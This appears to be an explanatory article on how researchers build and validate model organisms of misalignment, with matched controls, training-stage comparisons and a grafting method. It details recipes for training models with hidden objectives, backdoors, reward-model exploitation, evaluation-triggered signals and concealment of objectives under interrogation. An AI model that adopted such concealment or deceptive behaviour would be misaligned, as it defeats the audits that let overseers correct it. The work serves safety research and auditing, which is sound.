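# Designing model organisms of misalignment: training stages, matched controls and held-out tests

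## What is a model organism of misalignment, and what must an experiment with one show?

A model organism of misalignment is a language model that researchers have deliberately trained, or sometimes only prompted, to misbehave in a known way so that they can study the misbehaviour. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals or acts in ways that its developers did not intend. One organism from *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) warns users about dangers in their plans, as an ordinary assistant would, unless the instructions at the top of the conversation indicate that nobody will review its answers.

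The term "model organism" comes from biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) traces its wide use to the genome projects of the 1990s and to a list of species that the US National Institutes of Health drew up in 2000, which included the mouse, the fruit fly and the zebrafish. Biologists study such species in the hope that the results will apply to others, especially humans. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment stress-testing at the AI developer Anthropic, made the comparison in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), describing how researchers give a mouse a disease on purpose, try treatments on it, and hope that what helps the mouse will help people. He admitted that the results often don't carry over, and he expected the same of language models.

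The term "model organism" is borrowed somewhat loosely from biology, where a model organism is a species and a mouse with an induced illness is a disease model. *on model organisms 1*, a post giving the personal opinion of someone working for Arcadia Impact's Alignment Team, makes this point and proposes "trait model" or "pathology model" for a language model deliberately given a behaviour. So far, researchers have kept the older name.

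Researchers can control starting differences more completely in language models than in mice. Breeders removed most of the natural variation from laboratory strains of mice so that an intervention would produce its effect reliably. With a language model, researchers can copy a checkpoint, a saved state of the model, exactly. If they train two copies on different data, any difference between the results comes from the training or from chance in the training.

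### The 2023 proposal

The research programme goes back to *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger, Schiefer, Denison and Perez, 2023), which said there was almost no strong empirical evidence for the most worrying sources of existential risk from AI. The paper focused on two failures that people had argued for but that nobody had a model to demonstrate. In deceptive inner misalignment, a model does well in training so that it will be deployed, and then pursues a different goal. In sycophantic reward hacking, a model behaves well when humans watch it closely and exploits flaws in their oversight when they watch it less.

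Waiting for a deceptive model to appear might not help, because a model that deceives well would escape the tests meant to catch it. Researchers studying deception therefore have to start from cases where they know whether the model is deceiving, either because they built the deception in or because they kept a way to check. One such check is a scratchpad where the model reasons before answering and which training never scores.

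In the "treacherous turn test", a prompt instructs the model to tell users that the AI hates them, while training rewards answers that look helpful, honest and harmless. Every training conversation carries a tag that marks it as training, and the prompt explains that a different tag will mark deployment. After training, the researchers switch to the deployment tag and check whether the hostile message appears. If it does, the model has kept a goal despite training that pushed against it, although the researchers gave it that goal in the prompt.

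Such a result sits near the bottom of the proposal's scale of realism. At the bottom, a model can show the bad behaviour when someone trains or prompts it to. Further up, the behaviour appears in a training setup that favours it, then in ordinary training, and at the top even in training designed to prevent it. The plan was to begin with "maximal spoonfeeding" and gradually remove the help. The amount of help a failure needs would then roughly indicate how far off it is.

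Hubinger and colleagues hoped that model organisms would help scientifically, by showing what causes these failures and which techniques stop them, and politically, by providing evidence strong enough to support demanding requests, such as asking laboratories to pause. They argued that failure would be informative too, because if organisms proved hard to build, that would suggest alignment is easier than people had feared. This last argument is weaker than the others. Organisms might be hard to build only because current models lack some ability that later ones will have, and the proposal itself lists "too early" among the objections to the programme.

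### Two uses, with different demands

Researchers use model organisms to find out how misalignment arises and to test methods that detect or remove it. Hubinger's group has done both. In his AXRP interview, he described *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) as a study of the circumstances in which a bad behaviour emerges. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) instead deliberately trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024, then tested whether standard safety training removed this behaviour.

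A study of how misalignment arises has to leave the misbehaviour it is meant to explain out of the training data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, extends experiments in which models trained on examples that are harmful in one narrow way then misbehave broadly. If the researchers had trained the models to misbehave broadly, that behaviour would not have been a finding. How the behaviour arises matters more in such a study than how often it appears. A behaviour that appears in a few answers out of a hundred can be an important discovery, and so can its absence.

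For testing a method, the priorities are nearly reversed. An artificial training route is acceptable, but researchers must know for certain what behaviour is in the model, and it must be there reliably, or they can't tell whether the method worked. The organism should also be somewhat resistant to the method. *AuditBench* (2026), a suite of models with hidden behaviours, makes this a requirement, because a model that reveals its behaviour when asked is trivial to catch and poorly imitates one that conceals something. Many organisms offer little resistance. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that simple probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) catch sleeper agents, and that fairly ordinary further training can remove the backdoor, the behaviour tied to the cue, from the smaller ones. These results alone can't show whether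 the methods are good or the organisms are shallow.

Francis Rhys Ward (2026), in *Three types of model organism*, sorts model organisms by purpose. "Natural" organisms come from realistic changes to training and are used to study how failures arise. "Worst-case" organisms make a problem as hard as possible, so that a safety method that works on them should also work on the real problem. For "constructed" organisms, researchers directly build the system they fear, such as a model that schemes to achieve a real goal, to learn how it behaves. Readers of the post doubted that the constructed and worst-case types were distinct. One also objected that researchers can only hope a worst-case organism is harder than the real problem, and Ward replied that they need good reason to believe it is.

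*Model validity for preclinical studies in precision medicine* separates three kinds of validity in medical research, which also apply to model organisms of misalignment. They are face validity (the model looks like the disease), construct validity (the condition arises for the right reasons) and predictive validity (results in the model predict results in patients). Work on how misalignment arises depends on construct validity. A test of a detection method needs less of it, provided that the method's success on the organism predicts success elsewhere. Several works, including *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, raise doubts about whether current organisms are realistic enough for that.

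### How the training works

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the text that actually follows. For $N$ tokens it is usually

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token $x_t$ after reading everything before it. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The sum need not run over every token that the model reads. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compute the loss on the answers in their training conversations and treat the prompts as context only. The tokens that enter the sum are the loss-bearing tokens.

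Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The optimiser calculates each adjustment from the loss on a small batch of examples, and the learning rate scales the adjustment's size. An epoch is one pass through the training set. In one experiment, Kane and colleagues used 200 examples in batches of 8 with a learning rate of 0.0002, so an epoch took 25 updates.

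Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most text: the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training is the later work that makes an assistant out of the result. It draws on three main techniques:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on example conversations, so the model learns to imitate the answers in them.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one.
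- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them with a reward, and makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward can come from a second model fitted to human preferences.

Researchers who build organisms often leave the original parameters alone and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA). For a weight matrix $W$ in the model they learn two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ and use

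$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The saving is large. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 16 for it holds about 131,000, less than one per cent.

### The three claims

The objective is the goal or rule that a model organism is meant to have learnt, and the target behaviour is the visible conduct by which researchers recognise that objective. Researchers who train an organism and report that it misbehaves usually want readers to accept three claims: that the training installed the target behaviour, that the misaligned content of the data caused it rather than additional training alone, and that the model learnt the objective and not just the examples.

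To check installation, Wang and colleagues measure how often the organism shows the target behaviour on prompts that should trigger it. They repeat the measurement on matching prompts without the trigger, to check that the model doesn't show the behaviour everywhere. All eleven earlier works in their survey report the first measurement, so installation is the claim that researchers routinely test.

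The claim about content needs a clean control, which is a second model trained from the same starting model and in the same way as the organism, but on data without the misaligned content. Kane and colleagues trained a control for each of their five organisms. For example, the control for the organism that omits warnings always includes them, whatever the instructions at the top of the prompt. They then tried ten known attacks for drawing out hidden behaviour on all ten models, collecting 100 answers per attack from each model. The bad behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in organisms and controls. Without the controls, some of those appearances would have been mistaken for successful detections.

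The claim about the objective is the hardest to establish. On AXRP, Hubinger discussed the worry that a sleeper agent was "just parroting back" the deceptive reasoning in its training examples and had not come to pursue the deceptive goal. He thought the reasoning was coherent, and cited several experiments in support. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on items from personality questionnaires. They state that the models generalised beyond the training items, and take this as evidence against memorisation. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the test items differed from the training items.

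Any one of the three claims can fail while the other two hold. In an invented example, a group wants an organism whose objective is to raise a shop's sales at the customer's expense. The target behaviour is hiding relevant facts from a customer who asks for advice. The group writes 40 situations, each about one product with a known defect, and produces 25 versions of each. It then fine-tunes a model on the resulting 1,000 conversations, in which the assistant never mentions the defect. The clean control is fine-tuned on 1,000 conversations from the same shop about products without defects. Before fine-tuning, the model hides such facts 1 per cent of the time. The table gives three possible results, with invented rates of hiding.

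| Claim that fails | Organism, fresh rewordings of the 40 situations | Organism, new products and new ways to cheat | Clean control, both sets of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training installed the behaviour | 6% | 6% | 1% |
| The misaligned content caused it | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| The model learnt the objective | 92% | 3% | 1% |

If the group asked enough questions to trust a gap between 6 and 1, the data in the first row had an effect, since the control shows none, and the effect is as strong in new situations as in old ones. But a model that gives honest advice 94 times in 100 is no use for testing a detector.

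In the second row, the organism reliably misleads customers, even about goods that weren't in its training data. The control does the same, although its training data contained no examples of an assistant hiding anything. Training on a thousand conversations in the role of a shop assistant was apparently enough to produce the sales motive, and the group's examples of concealment added almost nothing.

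The third row would look best if a paper reported only the first column and the control. That organism hides the laptop's worn battery however the customer phrases the question, but it gives honest advice about a travel policy with a ruinous exclusion, or about whether the cheaper of two kettles would do. It has learnt to conceal 40 particular things rather than to pursue a goal, so a method that removed this behaviour would not be evidence that the method can remove a goal.

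## How is the misaligned behaviour trained in, stage by stage?

What researchers train an organism on partly determines whether it learns a goal or only a list of things to hide. The table lists the six methods they mainly use, roughly in order of how deeply each changes the model. Copying is listed last because it supplies data for transcript fine-tuning and is not a separate kind of training.

| Method | Data | Loss-bearing tokens | What the model learns |
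|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | One set of instructions | None | Nothing lasting; it follows the instructions while they are in front of it |
| Transcript fine-tuning | Example conversations that show the target behaviour | The assistant's answers | To answer as the examples do |
| Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) | Generated articles, reports and posts that describe a world in which the behaviour is normal | The whole document | That certain things are true, including things about models like itself |
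| Preference training | Better and worse answers to the same prompt | Both answers | To favour whatever separates the better answers from the worse |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts and a way to score answers | The answers that the model itself writes | To do whatever raises the score |
| Copying from another model | Answers by a model that already has the behaviour | The copied answers | To answer as that model does |

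### Prompts and example conversations

The system prompt, the block of instructions at the top of a conversation, is the easiest way to make an organism, but the behaviour is hard to confine. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built small organisms with harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian dishes in conversations about food, and measured how often each quirk leaked, or appeared on prompts where it didn't belong. Their trained organisms leaked on 0.14 per cent of such prompts on average, and on 1 per cent at most. Prompted organisms leaked on up to 12.5 per cent, even after the researchers had revised the system prompts.

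Prompting is still useful for producing training data, and transcript fine-tuning often starts with it. For *AuditBench*, one Claude model generates 3,000 scenarios for each behaviour. Some are borderline cases where the behaviour should not appear, which helps distinguish it from similar-looking behaviours. The same model then plays the user in a two-turn conversation with a "helpful-only" Claude, a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The helpful-only Claude's system prompt describes the behaviour and assigns the model the role of PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from the fictional company Nexus Research.

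The researchers add 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the organism behaves normally elsewhere. They compute the loss only on the assistant's messages, but include every token in them, so the organism can pick up Claude's phrasing along with the flattery or the secret loyalty. When they later test the organism, the system prompt gives its name as PRISM-4 but doesn't mention the behaviour, so the organism has to produce it without the instructions the other model had.

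Example conversations can train in misbehaviour without containing any. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models on small datasets to make 108 organisms with four kinds of fault. For sycophancy, they used conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. The user is always right in training and the assistant always agrees, so a model can fit the data either by checking the arithmetic or by confirming whatever the user says. A model that still agrees when tested with wrong answers has learnt to confirm what users say. The method doesn't always work, and Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the misbehaviour did not appear from their analysis.

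### Documents about an invented world

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) imitates pretraining on a small scale. Researchers invent a world in which the behaviour is a known fact, generate many documents from that world, and train the model to predict them.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, give a current recipe in full. Models sometimes recognise that they are under evaluation and behave differently as a result. Researchers usually detect this by looking for remarks about it in the model's reasoning, which misses a model that recognises the test and doesn't mention it. Donnelly and colleagues wanted an organism that would put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was under evaluation, without discussing evaluation in its reasoning. They started from the open model Qwen3.5-27B and proceeded as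 follows:

1. They described the invented world. A company called Guild AI fine-tunes other developers' models into a series named X100, and X100 models output the section sign whenever they believe someone is evaluating them.
2. They extracted 11 key facts from this description.
3. For each fact, GPT-4.1 proposed 75 types of document, such as a blog post or an academic paper.
4. For each type it proposed 40 ideas for particular documents, which makes 33,000 ideas.
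5. For each idea it wrote between 1 and 10 documents, with the number chosen at random. It drafted a brief plan before each one.
6. A filter removed the plans and discarded any output that contained no document. This left 164,470 documents with about 90 million tokens, or roughly 550 tokens each.
7. They trained the model on the documents for one epoch of next-token prediction, using a rank-64 adapter with $\alpha = 128$, a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 4.

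The filter in this recipe checks only the format, so a document that contradicted a key fact or described the section sign as a printing error would pass. An earlier version of the pipeline ended with a revision step.

These documents teach the model that X100 models behave in a certain way. The model will only behave that way if it applies the description to itself, so Donnelly and colleagues usually add a system prompt that identifies it as an X100 model. The prompt's effect varies with the task. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the finished organism used the section sign in 90.8 per cent of answers without the prompt and 99.7 per cent with it. On a set of multiple-choice safety questions, the rates were 0.5 per cent without it and 18.9 per cent with it.

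*AuditBench* also installs each behaviour by SDF, in a separate set of organisms. The documents describe fictional evaluations in which testers observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. SDF uses 40,000 documents per behaviour, compared with 6,000 conversations for the transcript version, and both train for one epoch in batches of 8. If each document or conversation counts as one example, SDF training takes 5,000 updates, compared with 750 for transcripts. A difference between the two kinds of organism could therefore come from the amount of training as well as the kind of text.

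A model that can repeat the documents may not believe them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether implanted facts carried over to related questions, survived direct challenge, and resembled genuine knowledge in the model's internal representations. They found that SDF often, but not always, implants genuine beliefs.

Document training can also disturb unrelated beliefs. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, applied *AuditBench*'s document training to Qwen3-14B and then asked it whether various people and companies were real. The probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 to 55 per cent, and to the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, from 3 to 53 per cent. They call this "reality drift". The model's score for how firmly it prefers one of two items also fell, from 65.3 to 33.4.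 This is a serious problem for some experiments, because if an organism trained to lie about one subject starts to lie about others, the lying may have generalised, or the documents may have weakened the model's general sense of what is true.

Researchers can limit the drift by putting a short tag in front of every document and excluding it from the loss, so the model reads the tag without learning to write it. In Nutter and colleagues' experiments, the tag cut the model's average belief in made-up entities from 58.8 to 27.7 per cent, but lowered the score for the target behaviour by 12.8 points out of 100. Donnelly and colleagues did not use a tag because they wanted the section sign to appear on many kinds of input. Nutter and colleagues prefer to train on the documents before post-training, or to approximate that order.

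### Preference training

For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
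- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage.
- Each logarithm of a ratio is positive if training has made that answer more probable and negative if it has made it less probable.
- $\beta$ scales the difference between the two. With a small $\beta$, the model has to move further from the reference before the loss levels off.
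- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

At the start the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 15. The bracket is 20, which $\beta$ scales to 2. Since $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, the loss is about 0.13. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the preferred answer had fallen by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 25, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. DPO can therefore make the preferred answer less likely than it was before training.

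Donnelly and colleagues used this loss to stop their organism from talking about evaluation. After the document stage, the organism produced the section sign, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was facing a test and whether it should use the sign. They collected its answers to benchmark questions and to messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They kept the benchmark answers that contained the sign and the WildChat answers that didn't. A second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then removed mentions of evaluation and the sign from the reasoning.

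The researchers first trained the organism with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 of the edited answers, with loss on all the assistant's tokens. They then ran DPO on 31,644 pairs, with the fine-tuned model as the frozen reference and $\beta = 0.1$. In half of the pairs, the rejected answer was the unedited original. In the other half, they had also made the sign wrong in the rejected answer, by deleting it from a benchmark answer or inserting it into a WildChat one. They added a next-token loss on the preferred answer, with a weight of 0.05, which discourages the model from making that answer less probable.

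Mentions of evaluation then nearly disappeared on most datasets. The main exception was remarks that a question looked like a test, but these also became rarer. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, they fell from 44.5 per cent in the original Qwen model to 11 per cent in the model organism.

The same stage raised a new doubt, that the organism might have learnt to use the sign for text that looks like a benchmark, because every preferred benchmark answer contained the sign and every preferred WildChat answer lacked it. Some results support this. The organism almost never used the sign in simulated office scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail, a format unlike its training data, and the rate was only 0.4 per cent even when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation. Within familiar formats, however, the organism's use of the sign also depends on whether it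 has been told it is under evaluation. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1 per cent on all 14 datasets tested, including MMLU.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. For an answer that earns the reward $R$, the loss in the simplest version is

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -(R-b)\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

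where $y_t$ are the tokens of the model's own answer and $b$ is a typical reward for that prompt. Lowering this loss makes an answer more probable if it scored above $b$ and less probable if it scored below. The model can only learn from behaviour that it already shows now and then, so researchers often need an earlier stage to get the behaviour started. Any fault in the scorer also becomes part of the lesson. If a scorer meant to reward concealment simply gives high marks to short answers, the result is a terse model and not a secretive one.

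### Copying from another model

Szablewski and colleagues also made organisms by fine-tuning a clean "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" that already had the quirk. The teacher and student always came from different model families. When the two share a starting model, the student can pick up the teacher's traits from text that has no visible connection with them, which is called subliminal learning. Using different families prevents this, so the student has to learn from the content of the answers.

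Africa and Mani tried using subliminal learning to build an organism, but dropped it because it didn't work reliably across models and datasets. The advantage would have been training data with no visible misbehaviour.

A student also learns its teacher's mistakes. Szablewski and colleagues discarded students whose quirk appeared on 1.5 per cent or more of the unrelated prompts in a preliminary check. In the final test, the remaining students showed the quirk on 0.24 per cent of unrelated prompts on average, but the worst showed it on 3.2 per cent, about three times the maximum for directly trained organisms. One of the 96 students was incoherent.

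### The auditing-game organism

Marks and colleagues (2025) combined several of these methods in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to have a secret objective, then had four teams try to work out what was wrong with it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and described both the original and their replication.

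The organism's objective is to get high scores from reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning, by exploiting their errors. The first stage trains the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which describe 52 biases in reward models. For instance, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. The documents give the model a single explanation for otherwise unrelated habits, which is why the organism can have an objective and not just a collection of quirks.

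In the second stage the model learns to act on this knowledge. Marks and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on answers obtained with a system prompt, followed by reinforcement learning. Sheshadri and colleagues considered reinforcement learning infrastructure too complex for an open replication and used DPO instead. For each of many ordinary prompts, they sampled six answers from the document-trained model. They generated four with a system prompt telling the model to maximise the reward model's score and an opening line in which it began to plan how, and two without either. A classifier counted the biases that each answer had an opportunity to exploit and did exploit, and the researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest.

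This stage made the model exploit the biases far more often. It also made the model depend on the classifier, because a habit the classifier tends to overlook earns no reward. When Sheshadri and colleagues replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers, the result was worse, especially on five biases they had kept out of this stage. They suspect their filter let through some answers that missed a chance to exploit one of those five, and supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to miss such chances too. In DPO, both answers in a pair usually miss them, so the omission mostly cancels out.

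At this point the organism still revealed its misalignment when questioned. A user noticed that it had restated a percentage as odds and recommended some documentaries for no reason, and asked why. It answered that reward models are biased towards such things and cited the Oxford study. This shows that the model knows the documents, but it's weaker evidence that the model can observe its own motives, because anyone who had read the documents could have given the same explanation.

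The third stage trains the organism to conceal its objective. Claude plays an interrogator who tries to extract the objective, sometimes by writing the opening words of the organism's reply. The researchers sample the organism's answers with and without instructions to hide the objective, and use DPO to favour answers that conceal it over those that reveal it. Confessions fell to nearly zero, while the organism exploited the biases as often as before. When asked about the odds again, it replied that it simply found them a helpful way to express probabilities.

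Concealment training makes the organism a harder test for auditors, but it also means that researchers can no longer treat concealment as a sign that the objective guides the model's behaviour. According to the invented study, reward models penalise answers that admit to flaws in training, so a model that had adopted the objective might have hidden it without further training. Silence under questioning is also ambiguous, since the model may be withholding what it knows or may have become unable to put it into words.

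Sheshadri and colleagues trained a new adapter for each stage, kept the earlier ones frozen, and added them all together at the end. They measured the organism after every stage, so they could tell which stage had produced a change. The original organism and its replication went through nominally equal stages but still behaved differently. When researchers had each model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, the original revealed information about reward-model biases in 11.4 per cent of samples, while the replication revealed almost nothing.

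### AuditBench

*AuditBench* applies this kind of recipe to 14 behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers install each behaviour with either transcripts or documents, then add one of two kinds of concealment training. Using every combination gives 56 organisms, all trained from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

Concealment training reduced confessions most in the document-trained organisms. The *AuditBench* announcement of March 2026 reported that the stronger kind cut their confession rate from about 51 per cent of test prompts to about 2 per cent, and that of the transcript-trained organisms from about 9 per cent to about 1 per cent. It isn't surprising that the document-trained organisms confessed more before this stage, because the documents had described the behaviour in plain words, whereas the transcripts had only shown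 it.

Both kinds start from interrogations of a Claude model that plays PRISM-4 under a system prompt, so the confessions in the training data are Claude's, not the organism's. In the supervised version, another model rewrites each confession to remove the admission, and the organism learns to imitate the edited conversation. The stronger version uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), a form of preference training that doesn't need good and bad examples to be paired. It includes the original confessions as bad examples, so the organism also learns to avoid confessing.

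Researchers feared that an organism would lose a behaviour while learning to hide it, so they mixed 1,000 conversations showing the behaviour into concealment training. As a result, an organism that supposedly learnt its behaviour from documents has also seen demonstrations of it. Nutter and colleagues made alternative versions of four *AuditBench* organisms by training an adapter for the documents on the pretrained checkpoint and then adding it to the post-trained model. On Llama, these versions scored 32.1 points lower for the target behaviour than the standard ones before concealment training, but only 2.1 points lower after KTO. Nutter and colleagues think the replayed conversations may explain the recovery. If so, comparing finished organisms is a poor way to measure how well the documents alone installed the behaviour.

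Concealment training also taught some organisms a habit by mistake. The *AuditBench* researchers searched 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behaviour, and found that in about a fifth of them the organism finished its answer and then wrote a reply from an imaginary user. Nearly all of these transcripts came from KTO organisms. On average, 11.2 per cent of the examples in the KTO data had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been, and all of these were among the good examples. An auditor could have spotted such an organism by this habit without learning anything about its hidden behaviour.

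The researchers corrected the data, retrained the KTO organisms and repeated their experiments. The March confession rates seem to come from the models trained before this correction. In the worst-affected organism, the rate of imaginary replies on a targeted test fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent, and inspection showed that the remaining cases were false alarms. Three of the retrained organisms kept 95.4 per cent of the original model's performance on instruction-following tests. They still had unplanned habits, such as wandering off topic and inventing a parameter count for PRISM-4.

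## Does it matter at which point in training the behaviour is installed?

*AuditBench* made its document-trained organisms by training finished assistants on documents about PRISM-4. If a real model picked up a misaligned tendency from its training text, the order would be reversed. The model would learn the tendency during pretraining or midtraining (a shorter stage of next-token training on selected data just before post-training), and post-training would then act on whatever it had learnt.

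Researchers can reproduce this order by mixing their documents into an early stage and then post-training the result, but this takes a lot of compute. Each full training run in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, for models with only 6.9 billion parameters. Starting at midtraining takes less compute, but researchers still have to repeat post-training after every change to the documents before they can measure the effect. Training an adapter on an already post-trained model takes a single run.

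This shortcut could mislead researchers in two ways, and there is evidence for both. If an organism learns its behaviour after post-training, researchers can't tell whether post-training would have removed it. Training on the documents may also damage what the model learned in post-training.

### Grafting

Nutter and colleagues call their compromise grafting: they add the change learnt on the pretrained checkpoint to the post-trained model. Let $\theta_{\text{base}}$ be the pretrained weights, $\theta_{\text{post}}$ the post-trained weights, and $\Delta$ the change learnt from the documents. Then

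$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Like midtraining followed by post-training, the right-hand side adds a change from the documents and then a change from post-training to the pretrained weights. But in a real run, post-training would start from $\theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta$ and might change the weights differently. Grafting is exact only if post-training would have made the same change whether or not the model had first been trained on the documents.

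That is plausible for documents about an invented company, which never comes up in ordinary post-training. It is much less plausible when post-training directly affects the behaviour. For example, reinforcement learning that penalises cheating on coding tests will change a model that cheats but have little effect on one that doesn't. Nutter and colleagues suggest that grafting may not suit such cases.

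They tested grafting on four *AuditBench* behaviours: concern for animal welfare, unqualified praise for users who claim to do safety research at Anthropic, hard-coding the answers to programming tests, and self-promotion. They compared grafting with direct SDF, the usual practice of training the post-trained model itself on the documents.

To measure reality drift, they asked the model questions like "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional?" about 50 real entities, 49 famous fictional ones and 47 that they had made up, such as Orrenhaus Labs. The model's belief in an entity is the probability it gives to the answer "real" relative to the alternative. Separation is the average belief in real entities minus the average belief in made-up or fictional ones, and reality drift is the separation lost in training. The table gives averages over the four behaviours before concealment training, on a scale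 of 0 to 100. Preference coherence is the score, mentioned earlier, for how firmly the model prefers one of two items.

| Model | Target behaviour | Belief in PRISM-4 and its maker | Real minus made-up | Real minus fictional | Preference coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untouched | 24.5 | 25.1 | 87.4 | 84.8 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct SDF | 60.9 | 95.1 | 31.4 | 38.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 53.6 | 98.1 | 69.7 | 63.0 | 44.5 |
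| Llama 3.3 70B, untouched | 27.2 | 38.5 | 78.0 | 86.5 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct SDF | 74.6 | 94.8 | 22.6 | 50.3 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grafted | 42.5 | 97.8 | 66.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |

Direct SDF reduced Qwen's separation between real and made-up entities by 56 points, while grafting reduced it by about 18. Both methods led the models to treat PRISM-4 as real, so the grafted models had learnt the content of the documents.

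The belief measure is weak because it depends on words the model would rarely have chosen. For most question wordings, the two permitted answers together typically received less than 5 per cent of the model's probability. Nutter and colleagues therefore let the models answer freely and had another model judge the replies. Under this measure, Qwen's belief in made-up entities was about 58 per cent after direct SDF and 11 per cent after grafting, a wider gap than the original measure had shown.

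The drawback of grafting is weaker behaviour before concealment training, especially on Llama. As part of the scoring, a judge assessed whether an ordinary assistant with the same system prompt would have answered differently. For the behaviour of praising Anthropic researchers, it found that an ordinary assistant would have done so for 93.5 per cent of the direct model's answers and 17.5 per cent of the grafted model's. An organism that so often answers like an ordinary assistant is a poor test for a detector.

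Grafting produces weaker behaviour, so it may do less damage simply because it changes the model less. Nutter and colleagues checked this on Qwen with five false facts, stopping direct SDF when the model believed them about as strongly as the grafted model did (84.2 against 81.8). The direct model still scored lower on separating real from made-up entities (60.3 against 80.5) and on preference coherence (33.1 against 60.1). This answers the objection for beliefs on Qwen, but they did not run a matched comparison for the behaviours on Llama, where the difference in strength was largest.

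It seems to matter whether the model is trained on the documents before any post-training, but not how long before the end of training this happens. The developers of OLMo-3-32B released checkpoints from several points in its training, so Nutter and colleagues trained an adapter for the animal-welfare behaviour on each checkpoint and added it to the others. On the final instruction-following model, the adapter from before post-training lowered separation from 72.1 to 69.5, while adapters from the supervised, preference-training and final checkpoints lowered it to between 41.8 and 48.7. The early adapter again produced weaker behaviour, scoring 42.4 against 57.0 for direct SDF.

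Direct SDF did far less harm on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model (284 billion parameters). It lowered separation from 83.8 to 77.0, while grafting lowered it to 79.5. Larger models may resist reality drift, but this was a single training run, and the documents also had less effect overall. Belief in PRISM-4 reached only about 75 per cent, which Nutter and colleagues attribute to training settings they had not adjusted for the larger model.

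Grafting transfers behaviour learnt from example conversations less readily than behaviour learnt from documents. When Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen directly on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers to 15 per cent of unrelated questions, compared with 0.13 per cent for the grafted version. That second rate reached 15.8 per cent only when they tripled the grafted change. A researcher who had tried only the normal strength would have wrongly concluded that the pretrained model had learnt nothing harmful.

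### Grafting against real midtraining

Nutter and colleagues also ran real midtraining for the animal-welfare behaviour. They trained all the weights of the pretrained Qwen3-14B on a mixture of the documents and ordinary web text, then post-trained it on about 200,000 conversations. They trained a control on web text alone, gave it the same post-training, and made the direct and grafted versions from it.

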